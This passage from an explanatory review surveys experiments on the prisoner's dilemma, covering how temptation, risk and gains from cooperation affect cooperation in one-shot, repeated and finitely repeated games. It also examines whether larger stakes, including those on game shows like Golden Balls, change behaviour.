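| 8 | 800 | 400 | 40 | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 28 | 42 | 53 |

In the first experiment, each participant played all eight games (a within-subject design). The experimenters recruited 162 Nottingham students and 160 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. Before each choice, participants had to correctly answer eight questions about how the decisions would affect both players' earnings. Again, they got no feedback between games and were paid for one of them, at 100 units to the pound or dollar.

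Each 0.1 increase in TEMPT lowered cooperation by 4.1 points among students and 5.1 points among online workers. Each 0.1 increase in EFF raised it by 2.5 points among students and 1.5 points among online workers. RISK had no clear effect in either group.

By this measure temptation mattered most, but the ranking depends on the unit. In games like these TEMPT can't reach 0.5, while EFF can come close to 1, so a step of 0.1 covers more of TEMPT's possible range than of EFF's. The next table instead gives the change in cooperation when an index goes from its low value to its high one, averaged over the four pairs of games that differ only in that index.

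| Change | Students, all eight games | Online workers, all eight games | Online workers, one game each |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISK from 0.55 to 0.90 | −2 points | −3 points | −1 point |
| TEMPT from 0.17 to 0.38 | −9 points | −11 points | 0 points |
| EFF from 0.20 to 0.60 | +10 points | +5 points | +8 points |

Among students, the changes in efficiency and temptation mattered about equally. Among workers who played all eight games, the change in temptation mattered about twice as much as the change in efficiency.

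Individual choices followed the payoffs only loosely. A quarter of the students defected in every game and 8 percent cooperated in every game. Some of the others switched in odd ways. At least once, 31 percent of all students cooperated in a high-temptation game but defected in the matching low-temptation game. For RISK, the figure was 37 percent. The averages therefore hide a good deal of indecision or error.

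### When each person sees only one game

People who see eight payoff tables in a row may react to whatever changes from one to the next, and they may guess that the experimenters want them to. Gächter and colleagues therefore ran a between-subject experiment in which each of 1,609 online workers played only one game, with about 200 workers assigned to each.

Temptation no longer had a detectable effect on average. The sample was large enough to detect an effect the size of the earlier estimate, which was −0.51 for workers who had played all eight games. The 95 percent confidence interval for the TEMPT coefficient now runs from about −0.25 to 0.19. RISK again had no clear effect. Only EFF did, and each increase of 0.1 in it raised the cooperation rate by 1.8 percentage points.

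However, the averages don't show that the effects of EFF and TEMPT depended on each other. When TEMPT was low, raising EFF increased cooperation by 14 points, from 47 to 61 percent in one pair of games and from 50 to 64 percent in another. When TEMPT was high, raising EFF added less than 2 points on average. Raising TEMPT lowered cooperation by about 6 points in the games with high EFF but increased it by about 6 points in the games with low EFF, so the two changes cancelled out in the average.

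With 200 people per game, the 12-point difference between the two effects of EFF has a standard error of about 5 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Among the workers who played all eight games, EFF similarly raised cooperation by about 10 points at low temptation and not at all at high temptation. Among the students, however, it raised cooperation by at least 9 points at both levels. For the online workers at least, a large gain from cooperation seems to have raised cooperation only when the temptation was small. Eight games allow many such comparisons, so this result needs to be tested on new data.

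The labels on the choices had a stronger effect on cooperation than any payoff. The experimenters labelled the two choices A and B and varied which letter stood for cooperation. Among people who played one game, the cooperation rate was 31 percentage points lower when cooperation was B. In the eight-game experiment, the label had little effect. Gächter and colleagues infer that most people in the single-game experiment expected the other player to choose A regardless of the payoffs.

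These participants had passed a test on the payoffs, so they could read the table. But if many of them chose A out of habit, or because they expected others to choose it, the experiment would understate how strongly payoffs affect people who think the choice through.

### Why would temptation matter only in comparison?

Gächter and colleagues offer an explanation based on salience, or how strongly something attracts attention. A T of 800 stands out more to someone who has just seen a T of 600 next to the same R of 500 than to someone who sees only one table. Temptation appeals to self-interest, so noticing it should make people more selfish.

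A wish to please the experimenters can't explain the whole pattern. S changed more often than T across the eight games, yet participants who saw all of them did not respond clearly to RISK. If they had reacted to changing numbers only because they felt obliged to, they should have responded to RISK too.

Practice is another possibility. In the eight-game experiment, cooperation fell by 2.3 points per game among students and by 1.4 among workers, even though nobody learned what their partners had done. Working through several dilemmas seems to make people more inclined to defect, and might also make them notice what defection pays. The experiments do not separate the effect of practice from the effect of contrast.

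Experimental design can change the practical advice. *Risk, Temptation, and Efficiency in Prisoner's Dilemmas* (Gaechter, Lee and Sefton, 2020), an earlier version of the work, found that temptation had the largest effect and recommended curbing it as the most important way to improve cooperation. The 2024 paper, which includes the single-game experiment, instead recommends increasing the benefits of mutual cooperation relative to mutual defection.

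Each design suits a different situation. A person who faces an unfamiliar choice once resembles a participant who sees one game. Someone who watches the payoffs of a familiar conflict change can compare the new payoffs with the old ones, so the eight-game results are probably the better guide to how they will react.

### Experiments that changed one or two payoffs

Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini (2016), in *Social surplus determines cooperation rates in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, also let each person play only once, but found much larger effects. They brought 348 people into a classroom at the University of California, Santa Barbara, in groups of 22 to 34. They paid everyone for their choice in a game with T = $7, P = $2 and S = $1, and varied only R between sessions.

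| R | TEMPT | EFF | K-index | Cooperation | Cooperation expected by people who did not play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 23% | 46% |
| $4 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 34% | 53% |
| $5 | 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 51% | 56% |
| $6 | 0.14 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 60% | 63% |

Cooperation more than doubled as R rose. The paper's title attributes this to the social surplus, meaning what the pair gains by cooperating. But EFF doubled and TEMPT fell by three quarters, while RISK stayed at 0.50, so we can't tell from the experiment which of the two changes people responded to.

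The estimates from Gächter and colleagues' single-game experiment don't resolve this. Applied to these payoffs, they predict that cooperation rises by only about 7 percentage points between R = $3 and R = $6, but it rose by 37. The estimates for students who played all eight games predict a rise of about 26 points, two thirds of it from lower temptation. So temptation may well matter to people who see only one game, if they are in a classroom and someone explains every outcome aloud. The comparison is rough, because a TEMPT of 0.57 is far outside the range that Gächter and colleagues tested.

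Two of the four games also fail the condition 2R > T + S, because T + S is $8 while 2R is $6 in the first game and $8 in the second. Cooperation rose from 51 to 60 percent between the two games that meet the condition, but the difference was only weakly significant.

Christoph Engel and Lilia Zhurakhovska varied P instead. According to a review of earlier work by Gächter and colleagues, each participant made choices in 11 games with the same T, R and S, and cooperation fell as P rose. A higher P raises RISK and lowers EFF, so participants could have been protecting themselves from exploitation or reacting to a smaller gain from cooperation.

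Ahn and colleagues came closer to isolating temptation. Their four games combined high and low values of T and S with fixed R and P, so EFF stayed the same while TEMPT and RISK varied separately. Greed had a larger effect than fear. But participants played all four games and learned the result after each, so their experiences could affect later choices. Participants who had coordinated successfully in games before the dilemmas were also more likely to cooperate, especially if they had played those earlier games with the same partner throughout.

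Schmidt (2001) did the reverse in *Dilemma games*, holding T and S fixed and changing R and P across six games. Greed and fear had similar effects. With T and S fixed, greed can rise only if R falls, which raises TEMPT, and fear can rise only if P rises, which raises RISK. Both changes lower EFF.

We would also expect greed and fear to have similar effects if people cared only about the gain from mutual cooperation. Greed, fear and the K-index add up to 1, so raising either greed or fear by 0.1 while holding the other fixed lowers K by 0.1. If cooperation depended only on K, greed and fear would appear equally important even though neither mattered in itself.

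Ivo Vlaev and Nick Chater varied K directly and found more cooperation when it was higher. In Gächter and colleagues' data, raising K by 0.1 increased cooperation by 3.8 points among students, by 3.0 points among workers who played all eight games and by 2.3 points among those who played one. K predicts cooperation in every group, including the one where TEMPT had no effect. But we can't use K to tell whether people are responding to temptation or to risk, because it combines the two.

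In *Redistributive Inequality in Cooperation Dilemmas*, Mantilla (2012) had participants play three games that varied greed (T − R) and fear (P − S). Fear reduced cooperation considerably more than greed did, even when people kept the same partner. This agrees with Mengel's finding on risk and contradicts the result of Ahn and colleagues.

One possible reason for such disagreements is that people differ in how they feel about risk. Two papers, by Au and colleagues and by Ng and Au, measured a game's riskiness as

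(R − S)/[(R − S) + (T − P)]

A cooperator's payoff varies by R − S depending on what the other player does, and a defector's varies by T − P, so a value above one half means cooperating is more of a gamble than defecting. Across four experiments with 16 to 28 games each, risk-averse people cooperated more in the less risky games, while risk-seeking people cooperated more in the riskier ones. An average over both groups could show no effect of risk even if everyone responded to it.

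However, this measure differs from Mengel's RISK and also depends on temptation and the gain from cooperation. In Game 1, for example, raising T to 800 lowers riskiness from 0.51 to 0.41. As Gächter and colleagues point out, riskiness rises when T falls or R rises, so risk seekers who cooperate in "riskier" games may be responding to less temptation or to a larger gain from cooperation.

### What people expect the other player to do

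Payoffs can change behaviour indirectly, by changing what people expect of each other. Gächter and colleagues asked participants how likely the other player was to cooperate. In the eight-game experiment, students who put this chance 10 percentage points higher were about 6 points more likely to cooperate in games with the same payoffs, and workers were about 4 points more likely.

Participants expected less cooperation when TEMPT was higher and more when EFF was higher. Gächter and colleagues estimate that these expectations account for 21 percent of the effect of temptation among students and 15 percent among workers, and for 37 and 23 percent of the effect of efficiency. Most of the effect of temptation was therefore direct, meaning that people with the same expectations of their partner still defected more when defecting paid better.

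These percentages assume that beliefs cause choices. Choices can also influence beliefs, because someone who has decided to defect may find it comfortable to believe that others will too. Charness and colleagues asked for guesses after people had chosen, and cooperators expected far more cooperation than defectors did. With R = $5, cooperators guessed 65 percent on average and defectors guessed 30 percent.

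To find out whether payoffs affect expectations on their own, the researchers also asked 199 people who had not played to guess the cooperation rates, with a $3 prize for a close guess. These people had no choice of their own to justify, and they still expected more cooperation when R was higher. But in the least favourable game, where R was $3, they expected 46 percent to cooperate, twice the actual rate.

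Expectations may also explain why RISK had so little effect in Gächter and colleagues' experiments. The loss from being exploited matters only to people who think the other player may well defect, and most of them want to defect even if the loss would be small. RISK can therefore change the choices only of the few who would cooperate with a likely defector if they stood to lose little.

Gächter and colleagues also combined payoffs and expectations in one measure. If q is the chance of cooperation that a participant reported, the measure is

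q × normalized gain + (1 − q) × normalized loss

This is the expected loss from cooperating, divided by the gain from mutual cooperation. For someone who thinks the other player is equally likely to cooperate or defect, it is 0.35 in game 1 and 3.30 in game 8. Cooperation was lower when this ratio was higher in all three groups, including the people who saw only one game. For them, the estimate implies a difference in cooperation of about 9 points between games 1 and 8, and the actual difference was 8. But as with K, the measure includes the gain from mutual cooperation, which may account for much of its success in predicting cooperation.

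Another approach is to use a sequential prisoner's dilemma, in which the second player sees the first player's choice before responding and so doesn't have to guess it. Sefton and co-authors had participants play eight such games. Second movers were more likely to return cooperation when defecting would gain them less, and when it would reduce the first mover's payoff more.

The second mover's gain, T − R, and the first mover's loss, R − S, determine how altruistic a player must be to cooperate with a cooperator. Temptation therefore does affect people who know that the other player has cooperated, in the way the model of altruism predicts. But these participants, too, played several games and could compare them.

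### Relative temptation or the amount of money?

This evidence only partly supports the claim that cooperation falls as relative temptation rises in games played once. The claim holds fairly well for people who compare several games, or who already know that the other player has cooperated. Among people who each see a single game, the gain from mutual cooperation predicts cooperation better, and the only large experiment that varied temptation separately found no average effect.

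Even where temptation clearly matters, these experiments can't show that people respond to the ratio rather than the amount of money. R is 500 in all eight of Gächter and colleagues' games, so raising T increases both TEMPT and the money a student gains by exploiting a cooperator, from £1 to £3. A student who looked only at the extra £2 would behave just like one who calculated the ratio. Likewise, when EFF falls from 0.60 to 0.20, the gain from mutual cooperation falls from £3 to £1.

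Ahn and colleagues also kept R fixed when they raised T, and in the classroom experiment by Charness and colleagues, each dollar added to R reduced the temptation by a dollar. To tell whether people respond to the ratio or the amount, an experimenter has to multiply every payoff by the same number.

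## What changes when the game is repeated?

If the same two players will meet again, a player who defects now can lose the other's cooperation later, so even someone who cares only about money may have a reason to cooperate.

The weight of those later rounds depends on the discount factor, δ, which is the value of a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff now. With δ = 0.9, a payoff of 100 in the next round is worth 90 now. People discount the future because they are impatient or because there may not be a next round. Experimenters usually control δ by having a computer decide at random after each round whether the game continues. If it continues with probability 0.75, then δ = 0.75 and the game lasts 1/(1 − δ) = 4 rounds on average.

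### How likely must another round be?

Suppose the other player follows a strategy called Grim, which means cooperating until someone defects and then defecting forever. A player who defects against Grim gains T − R once and loses R − P in every later round. Today, those later losses are worth (R − P)(δ + δ² + …), or (R − P) × δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when

T − R ≤ (R − P) × δ/(1 − δ)

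which rearranges to

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

In the original game (T = 600, R = 500, P = 200, S = 90), this equilibrium threshold is 100/400, or 0.25, so a one-in-four chance of another round is enough. With T = 800, R = 500, P = 400 and S = 180, it is 300/400, or 0.75.

Above the threshold, two players who follow Grim have no reason to change. But mutual defection is also an equilibrium at every δ, because nobody gains by cooperating with someone who always defects. Being above the threshold therefore makes sustained cooperation between selfish players possible but doesn't guarantee it.

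S doesn't appear in this threshold because the calculation assumes that the other player will start by cooperating. Now suppose the other player is equally likely to follow Grim or to defect in every round. Following Grim oneself costs P − S in the first round if the other turns out to be a defector. Grim is at least as good as always defecting when

(R − P) × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ (T − R) + (P − S)

which rearranges to

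δ ≥ (T − R + P − S)/(T − S)

The right-hand side, 1 − K, is the sum of the greed and fear ratios. Cooperation is then the safer choice at even odds, which game theorists call "risk dominant". To meet this threshold, the game must last at least 1/K rounds on average, which is 1.7 rounds in the original game and 6.2 in the harsher one.

| Game | Equilibrium threshold for δ | Even-odds threshold for δ |
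|---|---|---|
| Original game | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| All payoffs × 10 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Only S lowered to 20 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Only T raised to 800 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| T = 800, R = 500, P = 400, S = 180 | 0.75 | 0.84 |

Neither threshold depends on the size of the stakes. Multiplying every payoff by 10 multiplies both the immediate gain from defecting and the later loss of cooperation by 10. Adding a constant to every payoff also leaves the thresholds unchanged, but raising only T raises both.

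### What people do when the end is uncertain

In an early experiment from 1978, Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan found that repetition had only a modest effect. First-round cooperation rose from 19 to 36 percent as the chance of another round rose from 0.105 to 0.895. But participants played only one repeated game at each probability, so they had little opportunity to learn.

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled the raw data from 15 later papers, with 2,415 participants and 32 combinations of payoffs and δ. Most participants played many matches, each a series of rounds with one partner. For Roth and Murnighan's payoffs, the pooled data imply that the same increase in δ raises cooperation by about 13 percentage points in people's first match and 61 points in their fifteenth.

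The next table shows how often people cooperated in the first round of a match, depending on whether δ met each threshold.

| | First match | Seventh match | Fifteenth match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the equilibrium threshold | 34% | 14% | 17% |
| At or above the equilibrium threshold | 51% | 49% | 53% |
| Below the even-odds threshold | 36% | 16% | 20% |
| At or above the even-odds threshold | 54% | 56% | 63% |

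With experience, people largely stop cooperating in games where selfish players could not sustain cooperation, and only about half cooperate in games where they could. Meeting the equilibrium threshold does little to encourage cooperation if players lose a lot when exploited. In one treatment, δ was 0.75 and the equilibrium threshold was 0.50, but a cooperator who met a defector lost eight times the gain from mutual cooperation. At most 5 percent of participants cooperated in the first round of their seventh match.

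Cooperation can be uncommon even when it is the safer choice at even odds. Two treatments with δ = 0.875 met that condition. In the seventh match, cooperation was 86 percent where the normalized gain and loss were both 0.33, almost the same values as in our original game, but only about a third where the gain was 0.5 and the loss 3.5.

To capture such differences, Dal Bó and Fréchette calculate how confident a player must be that the other will follow Grim, rather than always defect, before following Grim becomes worthwhile. The required probability is

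(P − S)/[(P − S) + (R − P) × δ/(1 − δ) − (T − R)]

whenever δ meets the equilibrium threshold. It is 5 percent in the treatment with high cooperation and 35 percent in the one with low cooperation. In the original game with δ = 0.75, it is 12 percent. Cooperation falls as this required confidence rises, especially when it is below one half. Multiplying all the payoffs by the same number leaves it unchanged.

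People's strategies follow a similar pattern. The table below gives the estimated share of participants who always defected in three games from Dal Bó and Fréchette's own 2011 experiment.

| Normalized gain | Normalized loss | Equilibrium threshold | Even-odds threshold | Always defect, δ = 0.5 | Always defect, δ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.57 | 1.86 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 91% | 66% |
| 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 76% | 11% |
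| 0.09 | 0.57 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 49% | 0% |

At δ = 0.5, the middle game meets the equilibrium threshold but not the even-odds threshold, and three quarters of participants always defect. At δ = 0.75, it meets both thresholds, and only 11 percent always defect.

These games don't separate the effects of temptation and risk, because the normalized gain and loss fall together. Across all the pooled experiments, raising the gain by 1 lowered cooperation in the fifteenth match by about 16 percentage points, and raising the loss by 1 lowered it by about 14. In the first match, the effects were 8 and 6 points.

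Dal Bó and Fréchette helped write the papers that supplied 73 percent of the participants, but they report that their main results also hold in other researchers' data. They also found that the scale of the payoffs had no significant effect after accounting for the normalized gain and loss.

### Is uncertainty about the other player really the obstacle?

If people defect because they don't know what the other player will do, removing that uncertainty should increase cooperation. In *Empirical Evidence on Repeated Sequential Games*, Ghidoni and Suetens let one player see the other's choice before responding in each round. This doesn't change the equilibrium threshold, yet cooperation rose by around 40 percentage points when the incentives to cooperate were intermediate. This is strong evidence that the equilibrium threshold alone doesn't fully explain cooperation.

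*Cooperation to the Fullest Extent Possible* reports an experiment with a modified game in which cooperating was no longer strategically riskier than defecting. In both repeated versions, fewer than half of the choices were cooperative. The paper attributes this partly to the complexity of repeated games and partly to remaining uncertainty that the usual models leave out.

Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko reduced the uncertainty further by having people play against a robot at different continuation probabilities. In an earlier version of the study, *Facing the Grim Truth*, participants knew that the robot followed Grim. Some still made errors, and others had a persistent bias towards cooperation. Cognitive ability predicted the errors but not the bias. People therefore depart from the selfish calculation even without a human partner to worry about.

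Social motives may also matter. Kölle, Quercia and Tripodi (2025), in *Social preferences under the shadow of the future*, note that earlier research explained cooperation in these games mainly by strategic self-interest. The thresholds apply to players who want only money for themselves, so an altruist could cooperate at a lower δ. Other researchers have extended the tests to games with more than two players. Martinez-Martinez and Normann, for example, hold the equilibrium threshold constant as the number of players changes.

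### When everyone knows the last round

If the players know which round is the last, the selfish argument for cooperation fails. Neither player can be punished for defecting in the last round, so both defect then. They will defect then whatever happens in the second-to-last round, so they have no reason to cooperate in that round either. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier round.

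People often cooperate anyway, and in Mengel's pooled data, temptation was the best predictor of how much they cooperated. Her working paper also reports that people resist temptation better in longer games. Temptation may matter more here than in one-shot games because, after a few rounds of mutual cooperation, players worry less about whether the other is a defector and more about who will defect first. The first to defect earns T instead of R.

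*Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) reanalysed five earlier experiments with 340 participants and also found that temptation had the larger effect on cooperation. A one-unit increase in the normalized gain from defecting against a cooperator lowered first-round cooperation by 4 percentage points, and the same increase in the normalized loss from cooperating with a defector lowered it by 2 points. Each additional round raised first-round cooperation by 3 points.

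Longer games might increase cooperation because backward induction takes more steps, or because they offer more rounds of mutual cooperation. To find out which, Embrey and colleagues ran an experiment with four combinations of payoffs and length, keeping R at 51 and P at 39. As before, the required confidence is the lowest probability of meeting a Grim player that makes Grim better than always defecting.

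| T | S | Rounds | Required confidence | First-round cooperation, matches 1–15 | First-round cooperation, matches 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 87 | 5 | 4 | 100% | 29% | 20% |
| 87 | 5 | 8 | 41% | 49% | 57% |
| 63 | 22 | 4 | 41% | 49% | 45% |
| 63 | 22 | 8 | 19% | 80% | 88% |

The two middle games require the same confidence, even though one has twice as many rounds. First-round cooperation didn't differ significantly between them, whereas people should have cooperated more in the longer game if the extra steps of reasoning mattered in themselves. Doubling the rounds made up for three times the temptation and twice the loss from being exploited. Because the temptation and the loss changed together, the experiment can't show which mattered more.

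Cooperation still broke down towards the end of each match. In the later matches, at most 4 percent of participants cooperated in the last round of any game. With practice, most people learned to cooperate until a certain round and then defect. In the eight-round game with lower temptation, the share of play that fitted this pattern rose from 57 percent in the first match to 89 percent in the last.

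This learning can hide the effect of backward induction. Beginners often defect early by mistake or switch back and forth, so cooperation in early rounds rises as they become more consistent. At the same time, players who expect their partner to defect in round seven learn to defect in round six. Embrey and colleagues simulated up to 1,000 matches, and cooperation kept declining, but slowly where the payoffs favoured cooperating. They also cite an experiment by Mao and co-authors in which 94 people played up to 400 ten-round games over twenty weekdays. About 40 percent of the players never defected first, and cooperation mostly stabilized after the first week.

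*New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) offers a theory in which players can sustain cooperation despite a known end. Each player chooses one probability of following Grim and applies it throughout the game. Full cooperation over H rounds is then an equilibrium if and only if

(H − 1)(R − P) ≥ 2(T − R)

This condition also depends only on ratios. The original game meets it with two rounds, while the one with T = 800 and P = 400 needs seven. Of the four games that Embrey and colleagues tested, only the four-round game with T = 87 fails the condition, and it had by far the least cooperation. But the theory also allows cooperation in the last round, when experienced players almost never cooperate.

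Players could instead put down a deposit that they lose if they defect. *Refundable Deposits* (2026) shows that, however long the game lasts, no such scheme can sustain mutual cooperation unless the amount at stake at least equals the temptation in the final round. That temptation is 100 in the original game and 1,000 if every payoff is ten times larger, so a deposit of fixed size can work at low stakes and fail at high ones.

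### When some rounds matter more than others

The thresholds for δ don't depend on the size of the stakes as long as the stakes are the same in every round. If all four payoffs instead grow by a factor γ each round, a payoff one round ahead is γ times as large and carries a weight of δ, so δγ replaces δ in both thresholds. If δγ is 1 or more, the later rounds outweigh any temptation. Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2016) likewise explain in *Starting Small* that rising stakes increase the effective discount factor because the future becomes more important.

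For example, in the game with an equilibrium threshold of 0.75, selfish players with δ = 0.7 can't sustain cooperation at constant stakes, but they can if the stakes grow by 10 percent a round, because δγ is then 0.77. Shrinking stakes have the opposite effect. In the original game, δ = 0.4 is enough at constant stakes, but if the stakes halve each round, δγ falls to 0.20, below the threshold of 0.25.

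TEMPT, K and all the other ratios are the same in every round of these games. Cooperation becomes easier or harder only because the amounts differ between rounds.

A single large round can have the same effect as shrinking stakes. In the original game with δ = 0.75, cooperation in all later rounds is worth 900 today, far more than the usual temptation of 100. If the present round is worth eight times as much as the later ones, the temptation is 800 and cooperation can survive. If it is worth ten times as much, the temptation is 1,000 and a selfish player defects. More generally, players can sustain cooperation in a round whose stakes are M times those of every later round only if

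M × (T − R) ≤ (R − P) × δ/(1 − δ)

At δ = 0.75, M can be as high as 9 in the original game but can't exceed 1 in the game with T = 800 and P = 400, so any unusually large round in the second game breaks cooperation. A slow response to defection also makes cooperation harder, because the defector can collect T several times before the other player stops cooperating.

Players who see a large round coming might still cooperate beforehand if they expect cooperation to resume after it. But if the large round also ends the relationship, they have no future cooperation to lose by defecting in it, and by backward induction they may defect in earlier rounds too.

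### Starting small

Two people who don't yet trust each other might do better to start with low stakes. Andreoni and Samuelson (2006), in *Building rational cooperation*, tested this with pairs who played two rounds. A round of size x had payoffs T = 4x, R = 3x, P = x and S = 0. The two sizes always summed to 10, so the experimenters could shift stakes between rounds without changing the total or the payoff ratios.

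Purely selfish players would defect in both rounds. Andreoni and Samuelson instead assume that many people want to cooperate if they think the other player is likely enough to cooperate, but that people differ in how likely that must be. Cooperating in the first round then makes the other player more willing to cooperate in the second.

Moving stakes from the first round to the second makes showing goodwill in the first round less risky and more rewarding. But if the first round is too small, people give up almost nothing by cooperating in it, so their cooperation reveals little about them. They can then cooperate in the first round to exploit their partner in the second. The best arrangement should therefore have a first round that is smaller than the second but large enough for cooperation to be informative.

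In five sessions, 110 people played 20 of these two-round games each, with a new partner every time. The computer chose the split between the rounds at random. Pairs earned most when the second round was about 1.5 to 2 times as large as the first.

In a follow-up, *Building Rational Cooperation On Their Own*, Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2018) let the players propose how to split the stakes between the rounds, and the computer then used one of the two proposals. Joint earnings were highest when 66% of the stakes were in the second round, compared with 64% in a new analysis of the original experiment. The difference wasn't statistically significant.

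The benefit was modest. According to the estimates for the original experiment, a pair earned about 2.5 units more when the second round carried two thirds of the stakes than when the first round did. Joint earnings averaged about 28 units, whereas mutual cooperation in both rounds would have earned 60 and mutual defection 20.

Participants gradually learned to start small. In the sessions with 20 games, the share who usually proposed a smaller first round rose from 36 percent at the beginning of the session to 54 percent at the end. In a session with 40 games, it rose from 45 to 64 percent.

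In the last ten games of the shorter sessions, pairs earned about 10 percent more than those in the original experiment, partly because the computer had often chosen poor splits. But when Andreoni and colleagues compared identical splits that put 40 to 60 percent of the stakes in the second round, earnings were still about 19 percent higher when players had chosen the split.

Cooperative people may be more likely to propose balanced splits, which would account for some of this difference. The proposals also seem to have worked as signals. If a player proposed a balanced split and the computer used a different balanced split, the player could tell that the partner had also proposed a balanced split. In the last ten games, such players were 22 percentage points more likely to cooperate in the first round than players whose own balanced proposal the computer had used, although this difference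 was only marginally significant.

These experiments show that how the stakes are divided between rounds can affect behaviour even when the ratios stay the same. They don't test whether larger stakes overall affect behaviour, because the total was always 10. Andreoni and Samuelson assume in their model that multiplying the payoffs in both rounds by the same number would leave behaviour unchanged.

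## Does multiplying every payoff change how people play?

Multiplying every payoff by 10 should leave cooperation unchanged if people respond only to payoff ratios, but should reduce it if they weigh a fixed moral value against the money. Few experiments test this directly, and their results depend on whether each person sees one size of stake or several.

### Payoff ratios and payment in 2,340 results

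*Institutions and Cooperation* (Jin, Spadaro and Balliet, 2024) makes the broadest comparison, pooling 2,340 cooperation rates from six decades of research with 229,528 participants. The rates come from prisoner's dilemmas and public goods dilemmas. In a public goods dilemma, each group member decides how much to put into a common fund that pays out to everyone.

The K-index can be calculated for both kinds of game. Suppose four people have £10 each, and every pound in the fund pays each of them 40 pence. If everyone contributes everything, each ends up with £16 (R), and if nobody contributes, each keeps £10 (P). Someone who contributes nothing while the others contribute everything gets £22 (T), and a lone contributor gets £4 (S). K is therefore 6/18, or 0.33.

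A regression in the supplement to *Institutions and Cooperation* estimates how cooperation varies with K, payment and other features of the experiments, holding the others constant. Cooperation is measured in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of cooperation to defection. The coefficient for K is 0.887, with a standard error of 0.091. The coefficient for paying participants according to the outcome of the game is −0.135, with a standard error of 0.087, so it is not distinguishable from zero.

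The K coefficient must describe the effect of a rise in the ordinary K index from 0 to 1, rather than a rise of one standard deviation. If it described the latter, K would explain most of the variation in cooperation, but Jin and colleagues found that it explains only about 2 percent.

On that scale, raising K by 0.1 adds 0.089 to the log-odds, enough to raise cooperation from 50 to about 52 percent. Raising T from 600 to 800 in the original game lowers K from 0.59 to 0.42, and the regression implies that cooperation would fall from 50 to 46 percent. Gächter and colleagues found an effect of almost the same size among online workers who each played a single game.

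When Jin and colleagues excluded experiments with computer or imaginary opponents, the K coefficient rose to 1.129, or nearly 3 percentage points for each 0.1 increase in K. These estimates are for experiments in which participants couldn't communicate, and K mattered much less when they could.

Among people who didn't keep the same partner, the payment coefficient corresponds to a drop of about 3 percentage points from a cooperation rate of 50 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a drop of 8 points to a rise of 1. Among those who did keep the same partner, payment was, if anything, associated with slightly more cooperation.

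The payment coefficient compares paid participants with unpaid ones, not large stakes with small ones, so these two coefficients can't show whether ratios matter more than amounts. Unpaid participants have no money at stake, so their choices may show what they would like to do, or what they think the experimenter wants to see. Paying them £5 gives their choices financial consequences. The regression doesn't measure the effect of raising the payment from £5 to £50, which would make those consequences larger.

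One of the additional regressions comes a little closer to testing this by comparing experiments that pay by lottery with those that pay without one. It shows almost no difference (a coefficient of 0.023, with a standard error of 0.091). A lottery lowers the expected value of each choice if the prizes stay the same, but experimenters can offer larger prizes to compensate.

Show-up fees also made no detectable difference, as we would expect if participants treat the fee as separate from the game. The coefficient is 0.011, and the confidence interval rules out an effect of more than about 2 points in either direction. But Jin and colleagues coded only whether there was a fee, and a small fee would hardly change TEMPT anyway.

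### Experiments that changed the amounts

Early psychology experiments gave conflicting results. Aranoff and Tedeschi (1968) tested 216 people and found more defection at larger stakes. Messé (1971) found the level of reward had no significant effect in a repeated game. People who signed up to earn money cooperated more than those who signed up for research credit, and instructions that helped people understand the game also raised cooperation.

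Clark and Sefton (2001) found in *The Sequential Prisoner's Dilemma* that second movers returned cooperation less often when doing so cost them more. According to Gächter, Lee and Sefton (2022), in *The Variability of Conditional Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, the significant drop came from doubling only the temptation payoff, T, so it does not show an effect of larger stakes overall.

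Doubling every payoff in our original game raises the gain from exploiting a cooperator from 100 to 200 but leaves TEMPT at 0.17, while doubling only T raises the gain to 700 and TEMPT to 0.58. Doubling only T also makes T + S larger than 2R, as it did in Clark and Sefton's experiment. Their result is therefore evidence about temptation and can't show what happens when all the payoffs grow together.

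Television shows come closer to multiplying every payoff, and they use much larger sums. On *Golden Balls*, two finalists each choose to split or steal a jackpot, so a larger jackpot multiplies every payoff by the same number. The American show *Friend or Foe* and a Dutch show used similar games.

- On *Friend or Foe*, almost half the contestants cooperated. Oberholzer-Gee and Waldfogel (2003), in *Social Learning and Coordination in High-Stakes Games*, found that their behaviour stayed the same as the stakes rose from $200 to more than $10,000.
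- On *Golden Balls*, jackpots ran from about £3 to £100,150. van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler (2012), in *Split or Steal?*, found that 73 percent of contestants split jackpots of up to £500, after which the rate fell to about 45 percent and stayed there.
- On the Dutch show, where the median stake was €1,683, Belot and colleagues found some evidence that cooperation *rose* with the stakes.

In a public goods experiment in South Africa, Kocher, Martinsson and Visser also found that larger stakes had no significant effect on cooperation or on how much participants punished each other.

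The rate of sharing stays flat at high stakes, which is hard to explain if people value a clear conscience at a fixed sum of money. If the other contestant is equally likely to share or steal, a contestant who offers to share a $200 pot gives up $50 on average, because stealing would bring an extra $100 if the other shares and nothing if the other steals. With a $10,000 pot, sharing costs $2,500. If the value of a clear conscience were fixed, many people who would pay $50 for it should refuse to pay $2,500. Either taking someone's money feels more wrong as the amount grows, or something else about appearing on television, such as the wish not to look greedy in front of an audience, is worth thousands of dollars to many contestants.

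These shows are imperfect prisoner's dilemmas, since P equals S. Contestants also talk beforehand, and producers choose who appears. But random draws largely determine the jackpots on *Golden Balls*, which is an advantage over quiz questions, because contestants who build up large pots by answering questions may differ in education or income from those who play for small ones.

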